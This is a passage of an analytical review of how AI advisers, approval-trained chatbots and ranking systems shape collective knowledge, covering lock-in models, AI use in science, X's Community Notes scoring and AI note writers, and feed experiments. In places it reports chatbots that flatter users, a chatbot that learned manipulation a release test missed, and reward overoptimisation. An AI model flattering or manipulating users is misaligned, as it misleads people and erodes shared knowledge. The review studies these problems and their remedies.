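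The simplest AI reduced the variety of strategies by 25% on average. Teams sometimes converged on something better, but they often made quick gains and ended with a worse final result, particularly when they had broad expertise and could have found good strategies by themselves. Teams with narrow expertise kept a small benefit. The AI did harm by drawing teams towards a merely good strategy too early and by using up rounds on advice that did not suit them.

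Personalisation looks much better here than in the studies of chatbots with user profiles, because the word means something different. The simulated AI fits its advice to a team's problem rather than to the team's opinions, and it knows exactly how much each change will help. The teams also see the true value of every suggestion and reject any that would not help, so bad advice only wastes a round. Fazelpour and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions leave out confirmation bias and advice that looks good but fails later. An approval-trained chatbot is most likely to do harm when those are present.

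### An AI trained on beliefs it has shaped

In that simulation the AI copies successful strategies. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, instead consider an AI that learns from what people believe and then influences those beliefs. Each person starts with one piece of unbiased evidence about some quantity. In every later round, person i's belief becomes

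(1 − βᵢ) × (average belief of the people i listens to) + βᵢ × (AI's answer)

where βᵢ is how much person i relies on the AI. The AI's next answer is

ρ × (its last answer) + (1 − ρ) × (weighted average of current beliefs)

so a low ρ means that it updates quickly. Everyone eventually agrees. The ideal outcome is the plain average of the original evidence, but people listen mostly to their own group, which gives a majority more than its fair share of influence.

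Suppose two-thirds of the population belong to the majority, and people are five times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. Without AI, the majority's evidence gets 76% of the influence on the final belief, more than its fair share of 67%. The table adds an AI trained on both groups in proportion to their size. The inputs are invented, and the results come from the paper's formula.

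| Majority's share of influence (fair share 67%) | Fast updating, ρ = 0.1 | Slow updating, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups give the AI a weight of 20% | 72% | 69% |
| Majority gives it 5%, minority gives it 60% | 79% | 72% |

The AI usually helps because it gives the minority's views their proper weight. It makes things worse in the lower left cell, where the minority adopts an answer that mostly reflects the majority, and the AI then learns from the minority's changed beliefs as if they were new evidence. Slow updating helps because the AI retains more of what people believed before they influenced one another.

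A designer who knew who relied on the AI could adjust its training weights accordingly. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the designer doesn't know this and the AI updates quickly, practically no weights improve beliefs across the whole range of societies they consider. Such weights do exist if the AI updates slowly enough. They also find that specialised AIs, each trained on the group that knows its subject and trusted mainly by that group, always lead to better beliefs than having no AI. Replacing them with one general system makes beliefs about at least one subject worse.

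In this model, people receive no evidence after the start, and the AI's only input is their beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) instead models people who keep measuring the quantity they want to know. Each user combines personal measurements with the AI's answer, and the AI combines the users' views. The users mistakenly treat the AI's answer as independent, although it already includes their own opinions.

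Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives each user's view and λ₂ the weight that each user gives the AI's answer, where 1 means as much as one's own. With N − 1 users, an opinion that passes to the AI and back returns with

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

times its original weight. If this number is at most 1, beliefs approach the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows faster than new measurements arrive, and the community becomes certain of whatever the early measurements happened to suggest. With 100 users and one AI, it is enough for both weights to exceed 0.1.

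The theorem proves only that the community never reaches exactly the right value. The average of 100 users' measurements typically misses by about a tenth as much as one measurement does, so the community could lock in a nearly right answer. It would do worse if users shared a bias, but the model assumes they don't. Qiu and colleagues also point out that people may give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking and other sources of knowledge work against lock-in.

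They then had 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano play people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The copies repeatedly consulted an authority that was secretly summarising their own views, and they converged near one end of the scale on all four topics. These were mostly matters of opinion, so the simulation shows a loss of variety rather than accuracy. Language models may also defer to an authority more readily than people do.

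Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations on a site that gave access to ChatGPT's models. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what users typed. This variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward after each of the three model updates they could test. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and are not sure what caused the drops. People may have changed what they used the chatbot for without changing what they believed.

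### Where approval enters

Even a candid adviser that didn't seek approval or engagement would cause these harms if everyone relied on it and it was sometimes wrong or learned from its own influence. The extra distortion in the Facebook model of ranked news, however, depends on an engagement objective, because it comes from rewarding endorsements.

*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe and Zhao, 2026) includes user feedback but assumes it is beneficial. It tracks five quantities: the size and quality of a shared archive such as Wikipedia, people's skill, an AI's skill, and how often people consult the AI. People and the AI both learn from the archive and add to it. If people write most of the archive and learn mainly by reading it, their skill and the archive grow faster than they would without AI. If the AI writes most of it and people learn mainly from the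 AI, the archive's quality declines along with the skill of both people and the AI.

In the model, training on human feedback always moves the AI's skill towards its maximum, and does so faster when people ask more questions. Strengthening this effect keeps the AI improving even while the archive gets worse. The RLHF experiments suggest that the assumption that feedback always helps is too optimistic when users cannot check the answers. If feedback lowered the AI's skill, the same loops would spread the damage to the archive and its readers.

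Nettasinghe and Zhao recommend stricter checks on AI-written material. In their simulation, the archive's quality levels off when they introduce these checks, but that run also assumes five times as much human writing as the run that collapses, and less AI writing, so the checks may be only part of the reason. When they fitted their model to Wikipedia, the estimated contribution of AI rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to a large amount afterwards. Because they used Wikipedia's page views to represent demand for AI, this estimate reflects a change in how new pages relate to editors and page views, not a count of AI-written articles.

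*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) models the effect of flattering chatbots on a community. A chatbot draws each simulated person towards a false belief, while friends draw them towards the average belief. In a network of 1,000 people, the community stayed deluded until the researchers added a few well-connected "teachers" who gradually learned the truth and ignored social pressure. When the teachers started out as mistaken as everyone else, a few who learned quickly did better than many who learned slowly. The model assumes both the pull of flattery and the teachers' immunity to it, so it cannot show how common such delusions are. It also assumes that people keep listening to teachers who contradict them.

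In a simpler model, Conlon and Schwardmann give two users with opposite opinions a flattering AI that has seen one piece of real evidence. If the users correctly discount the flattery, both move towards the evidence and so towards each other. If they underestimate the flattery, they converge less. Batista and Griffiths derive the extreme case, in which the average belief does not move at all.

Flattery and shared reliance may also interact. In the experiments on quarrels, people trusted the agreeable chatbot more than the critical one. If approval training raises trust in general, it could push a community past the lock-in threshold. With 100 users and λ₁ at 0.1, raising λ₂ from 0.09 to 0.11 increases the critical number from 0.9 to 1.1. But a flattering chatbot tells different people different things, which might preserve some of the variety that a uniform adviser removes. Nobody seems to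 have modelled both effects together, so it is unclear which would be stronger.

### Narrower topics and more papers

Hao, Xu and colleagues made the largest measurement of breadth in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, January 2026). They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and applied it to 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. The model identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75%. The researchers then used other software to give every paper a position in a space where similar papers lie close together, and measured how wide an area each of several samples of papers covered.

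Samples of papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than samples of other papers. The range was narrower in all six sciences and in over 70% of more than 200 subfields. Papers that used AI were also associated with 22% less engagement between scientists in follow-on work. Yet scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. As with the adviser who is right 90% of the time, each person has good reason to use the tool even if the group loses variety.

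The narrowing is small, and because it is a difference between two kinds of paper, it does not show that science as a whole became narrower. AI works best where data are plentiful, so AI papers could cluster in those areas without any change in what other researchers study. The software may also score papers that share a method as similar even when their subjects differ.

The study is even weaker as evidence about optimising for approval. The most common tools were ones such as support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which sort data or recognise patterns in images. Developers generally train these on known answers, and their output doesn't flatter users. The analysis of recent language models is preliminary, and the researchers left out computer science and mathematics. If AI did narrow these fields, the more likely causes are shared methods and researchers' preference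 for topics with good data.

AI can also broaden research. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, gave biologists predicted structures for many proteins whose structures were unknown. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that basic research on those proteins then rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins whose structures were already known. It found no similar shift in early drug development. The result fits the simulation by Fazelpour and colleagues, in which AI helped most when it did what researchers could not do themselves.

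The volume of research has changed far more than its measured breadth. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the preprint server arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers. On 1 October, arXiv introduced a temporary limit of two new submissions a month per author, including rejected papers, while it improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

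闻 (2026), writing for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that submissions in arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, while other categories roughly doubled. The same report says arXiv has complained about "thin papers" on narrow points and "salami papers", which split one piece of work into several. arXiv's cap on submissions per author did not reduce the total, which was about 42,000 in October according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers, and it does not limit growth in the number of authors.

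Salami papers are a good example of optimising a proxy, but the proxy is the number of publications, not engagement or approval. Universities and funders rewarded that number long before chatbots existed, and AI has made it easier to raise. Even a chatbot that bluntly criticised every draft could speed up the writing. Flattery might add to the problem by persuading people that a thin result is worth submitting, but we can't tell from submission counts whether it does. The counts also don't measure breadth, since twice as many papers could cover more topics or split the same ones into smaller papers. The harm to collective inquiry is clearer in filtering, because arXiv relies on volunteer moderators, whose time has not grown with the number of submissions.

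### Data that would identify the cause

Researchers would need to vary approval training and shared reliance independently to separate their effects. They could randomly assign research teams to assistants built from the same base model, some trained on users' ratings and some not. Within each condition, half the teams would all use the same assistant, and the rest would be divided among several. If shared reliance narrows research, teams using the same assistant should converge sooner, whether or not it was trained on ratings. If approval training is harmful, teams whose assistants were trained on ratings should be more confident, abandon fewer ideas and exchange less evidence, even when they use different assistants.

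Researchers should measure more than the number of topics. They could set problems whose answers they know but the teams do not, then record which hypotheses each team tests, when it drops them, whether it looks for contrary results and whether the whole community reaches the right answer. They would have to randomise separate communities of teams and not just individuals, because when people share results, each person's assistant also affects the others.

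Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies are best placed to run such trials, and that outsiders could use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers. Companies could also publish when they changed the weight given to user ratings, with measurements of sycophancy before and after. Researchers could then test whether scientists who used the affected models changed what they studied more than scientists who used other models. The WildChat analysis had the dates of updates but no measure of how each update changed the model's tendency to agree.

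## Community Notes: ranking by agreement across groups

A platform can also replace its proxy. X's Community Notes promotes notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful, even if few people react to them. Twitter began it in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note that scores well enough appears beneath the post for everyone. Ranking tweets by stated preference had also relied on people's considered judgements, but it removed tweets from the other side, whereas a Community Note needs the other side's approval to be shown.

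### How a note gets its score

At first, Twitter's rule was that at least 84% of raters had to find a note helpful, which a large group of like-minded raters could achieve alone. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement. It counts the three possible ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts each one as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

where μ is the overall mean, iᵤ is how generous rater u tends to be, and iₙ is how helpful note n is apart from its viewpoint. The last two numbers, fᵤ and fₙ, are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The software knows nobody's politics. It searches for the numbers that best reproduce all past ratings, and people who rate alike end up with similar values of fᵤ. In practice, according to Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, negative values correspond closely to left-leaning raters and positive ones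 to right-leaning raters.

If a rater and a note share a viewpoint, fᵤ × fₙ is positive. The model then predicts a high rating, so a high rating does little to raise the note's own term, iₙ. That term rises when people rate the note higher than their viewpoints would predict. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that a note is currently shown only if iₙ is at least 0.40, fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks.

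Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. To keep the arithmetic short, let μ + iᵤ be 0.2 for everyone, and let fᵤ be −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Note A delights the left, where 95% find it helpful, but only 10% of the right agree. The best-fitting values solve

0.95 = 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ

0.10 = 0.2 + iₙ + fₙ

Adding the two lines and halving the result gives iₙ = 0.325, so fₙ = −0.425. The note's term, iₙ, is the average of the two sides' ratings minus 0.2, so having four times as many raters doesn't help the left.

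The real software also penalises large values, and it penalises iₙ five times as heavily as fₙ. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on iₙ has the same effect as about nine extra ratings pulling iₙ towards zero. The fifth column includes both penalties.

| | Left finds it helpful | Right finds it helpful | All raters | iₙ with penalties | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 95% | 10% | 78% | 0.29 | No |
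| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.44 | Yes |

Note A would win a simple vote, but X would show only note B.

Because of the penalties, a note's score also depends on how many ratings it gets. If both sides rated note B in equal numbers, it would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40. With 20, it would score about 0.35 and stay hidden. A note that everyone found helpful would need about nine ratings to reach 0.40.

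### What a note does to a post

In Twitter's survey of December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. In a second survey in April 2022, with fresh notes, the new method's reduction was 26%. Luck may have inflated the 41%, because Twitter had used the first survey to select the method, but the second figure may also be lower because that survey included notes that scored below the bar for publication. Nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful.

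In the best-known check on accuracy, medical professionals judged about 97% of the Covid-19 vaccine notes they examined to be entirely accurate. That is an impressive record, but note writers have plenty of authoritative sources on vaccine safety to cite.

Notes also slow the spread of posts. When Twitter randomly showed or withheld notes, people who saw them were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the tweet. Later studies measured each post's total spread, and *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites falls of 46% and 62%. A larger effect on total spread is plausible, because when one person doesn't repost, fewer of their followers see the post. But these studies were not randomised, so other differences between posts with and without notes could explain part of the gap between their results and Twitter's.

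Most notes arrive too late to reduce a post's total reach by much. Laprevotte cites an average delay of 26 hours, while *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) measured 65.7 hours for notes written between January 2023 and May 2025. Notes have typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has already happened, so a note that cuts the remaining reposts by 46% reduces the total by only about 9%. Research cited in *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found about 50% fewer reposts when a note appeared within 12 hours, but under 10% fewer when it took about 48.

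X shows about 9% of notes, and in one study, 91% of posts with a proposed note never displayed one. Some of the hidden notes are bad or unnecessary. But Laprevotte found 178,783 notes that had passed all but one of the main formula's tests and would have passed the remaining one with more ratings like those they already had. Of the older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day. Engagement therefore still has some influence, since a note on a post that few people see may never collect enough ratings.

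Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence for it is stronger, on both sides, than the evidence for several notes that X has already published. On past data, adding this rule to X's own would have published 39% more notes. Randomly sampled raters gave the extra notes 86% favourable ratings, compared with 91% for X's usual notes. The rule would also have made cheating easier. In simulated attacks, five established accounts could get 17.7% of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0%.

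### Notes written by AI

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that in the early months, eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes shown to the public each day. In June 2026 a single system, SpaceXAI's Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes shown. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report that the number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. People still write notes, and human raters still decide which ones appear.

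Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared 1,614 of its notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters of all political leanings preferred the AI's notes on average, though the advantage was smallest on the right. Raters also marked them as more neutral and better sourced. A smaller share of the AI's notes reached the public, 13% compared with 18%, probably because they started later and so collected fewer ratings. They started later because X gave AI writers access to posts only after enough users had flagged them.

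These results measure approval, which SpaceXAI now optimises for directly. It trained one of the Community Writer's two models on what raters had found helpful. The system drafts up to three notes with each model, picks the most promising with a scorer trained on past ratings, and discards drafts that other models predict raters will reject. This resembles best-of-n selection with a reward model, in which Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation. Cross-party approval is harder to win with flattery than one user's thumbs-up, raters can follow a note's links, and one of the automatic checks compares the post with screenshots of the sources. But Miller and colleagues report how often raters approved the notes and how many people saw them, with no independent test of accuracy. Such a test matters more now because a mistake in one company's models could recur in many notes.

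Indicator, a news site, objects that a project meant to give ordinary users power over fact-checking has instead given that power to a handful of people who run bots. Keith Coleman, who leads product at X, replied that people clearly value the AI's notes. Both claims can be true, and note writing by humans was already concentrated. In Razuvayevskaya and colleagues' data, 10% of contributors wrote 58% of the notes.

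### Meta's version

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and introduce community notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It started with X's published algorithm. By Meta's own figures, it has shown 6% of the notes people proposed.

Meta then asked its Oversight Board, which advises it on content rules, where it should not launch the system abroad. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, recommended leaving out countries in crisis or protracted conflict, countries with a history of large disinformation networks, and, at first, repressive states with weak civil societies. The Board doubted that notes could deal with harmful misinformation given how few appear and how late. For example, VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* cites a finding by the think tank Demos that, during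 Britain's riots of summer 2024, notes on X were largely invisible to users while false claims were spreading.

In Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, the company partly accepted the Board's main recommendation and was still considering whether to expand Community Notes beyond the United States.

### When agreement and truth come apart

The scoring formula does not account for whether a note is true. If note A accurately corrected a rumour popular on the right, its ratings would be the same as in the table, and it would stay hidden. If a note repeated a mistake that both sides believe, and 85% of each side found the note helpful, its term would be 0.65 before penalties, easily enough for X to show it.

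The first kind of failure is probably much more common. The vaccine study suggests that shared errors seldom get through, at least on that subject, but it examined notes, so it could not count the false posts that had none. *Fact-check? (2026)* examined posts that users had asked to have verified. Roughly half were judged accurate, yet the share with a displayed note ranged from only 1.9% for sport to 5.1% for technology. In every topic, inaccurate posts received notes more often than accurate ones. The threshold makes displayed notes more reliable by leaving most posts without one. It will leave even more posts without a note on questions that divide people by party, including some questions where the evidence clearly favours one side.

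Another weakness is that the formula places everyone's viewpoint on one scale. The Oversight Board warns that in societies divided by religion, language or caste as well as politics, groups at opposite ends of that scale might agree on a note that misrepresents a minority. The formula would count their agreement as bridging a divide.

Raters can also start aiming for agreement. Since September 2022, contributors have gained or lost standing according to whether their ratings match the final outcome, and newcomers need enough standing before they can write notes. A person who is right when most others are wrong loses standing. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the average distance of minority-camp raters from the centre fell from 0.52 to 0.41 after the change. Among 1,202 people active both before and after, the correlation between shared viewpoint and ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53.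 Controversial subjects also attracted relatively fewer notes.

Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as people anticipating the majority's verdict. But ratings would also depend less on viewpoint if people had begun to judge notes on their merits, which was the purpose of the rule. Musk also bought Twitter within weeks of the change, which may have altered who took part and what they argued about. Established users shifted more than newcomers, as the conformity explanation predicts, but they had also known the site before Musk, so the purchase could explain the difference too. Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest weighting raters by how consistent they are, after allowing for their viewpoint, so that a reliable dissenter keeps some influence. In their tests this predicted ratings better than X's method, but either method could predict ratings well without identifying which notes are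 true.

### Feeds that demote hostility

Community Notes do not change how posts are ranked. A tax on endorsements would push platforms to change the ranking themselves, and three field experiments changed it directly.

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published an experiment in *Science* in 2025. For ten days during the 2024 US election campaign, a browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes in the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers, and moved those posts up or down. Moving them down made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and moving them up made people colder by a similar amount. According to the preprint, neither change significantly affected how often people liked or reposted.

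The second experiment, led by William Brady, gave 2,000 American users of Bluesky one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* summarises the results, which appeared in *Nature*. An engagement-ranked feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with a chronological feed. The third feed demoted people who post constantly, made toxic posts less likely to appear and favoured constructive ones. It consistently showed less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed. Because the third feed made all three changes at once, the trial cannot show how much of the difference came from limiting the most extreme users.

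The Bluesky trial also measured one kind of factual belief, users' estimates of what other people consider acceptable. Users with the engagement feed underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, while users with the third feed made more accurate estimates. Underestimating others' disapproval could affect collective inquiry if people keep quiet because they wrongly think everyone else tolerates abuse.

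The engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. After the election, users of the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. These results are encouraging, but platforms care most about whether people keep coming back. In the experiments Cunningham reviewed, engagement ranking raised long-run daily use only modestly, and a trial with fewer than 700 people per feed could easily miss an effect of that size.

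The third experiment, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, lowered affective polarisation only slightly, which is a reason not to expect large changes in attitudes from reranking alone. But its result is an average over five rankings, so it does not show that the effect Piccardi and colleagues found would fade.

The Bluesky users did not report lower satisfaction, although some theorists expect users to dislike more varied feeds. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) models a recommender that draws on a wider circle of each user's contacts, and finds fewer clusters of opinion but lower satisfaction. But the model defines satisfaction as how close content is to the user's own opinion, so the trade-off follows partly from that definition.

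### Remedies for agreeable chatbots

A chatbot's answer usually reaches only the person who asked, so nobody with a different view rates it. Developers have to bring in differing views some other way.

The simplest remedy is to tell the chatbot not to agree automatically. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first instruction is the clearest evidence that any of these remedies works on a current model, and also of the drawback, since users rated that version lower.

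The release-blocking tests that OpenAI promised after April 2025 are harder to judge. GPT-5 was less sycophantic, but this may be because OpenAI had also changed its training, and many users disliked the result. A test can block a release only for behaviour it measures, and a standard test missed the manipulation that Williams and colleagues' chatbot had learned.

Developers could instead balance the preference data so that the user's claim is right in half the comparisons and wrong in the other half. Suppose that users are right 80% of the time and that raters choose the correct answer 80% of the time. The answer that agrees with the user then wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of comparisons, and a crude reward model could learn that agreement is good in itself. With balanced data, the agreeing answer wins exactly half the comparisons, which removes that overall pattern from the data.

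But balancing corrects only for how often users are right. If raters choose agreeing answers for 60% of the wrong claims, agreeing answers still win 70% of the balanced comparisons. Chatbot Arena's voters seem to favour agreeing answers in this way when users make unjustified moral claims, so developers would also need to correct or discard some of the votes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show why it matters to separate valid from invalid claims, but they did not train a chatbot on balanced data or ask users what they thought of one.

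The most ambitious proposal would change what chatbots are optimised for. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that every provider should offer a widely accessible mode optimised for users' long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. With users' consent, the provider would ask days or weeks later whether they regretted a decision or had made progress towards a goal. The provider would also limit harm to other people and to the facts a society shares, and check whether the chatbot agrees with some groups more than others.

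The simulated shop offers some indirect support for their proposal, since training on ratings given in hindsight left customers better off. But regret about a relationship or a career takes much longer to appear than regret about a television. Anderson and colleagues therefore suggest training models to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. The prediction would be another proxy, and a chatbot could learn to exploit its errors.

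They answer the charge of paternalism by saying that users would choose the mode, see the reasons for any pushback and be able to overrule it. They respond to the objection that follow-up surveys are intrusive or unreliable by arguing that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which shapes people's lives without anyone auditing the effects. They also doubt that a new interface would be enough if the underlying model is still trained to please.

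It is a position paper with no trial, so nobody knows whether users would choose such a mode or stay with it. Anderson and colleagues list more accurate beliefs among the outcomes they want, but a follow-up question about regret would not measure accuracy. Because the mode is optional, it would least affect the people who most want a chatbot to agree with them.
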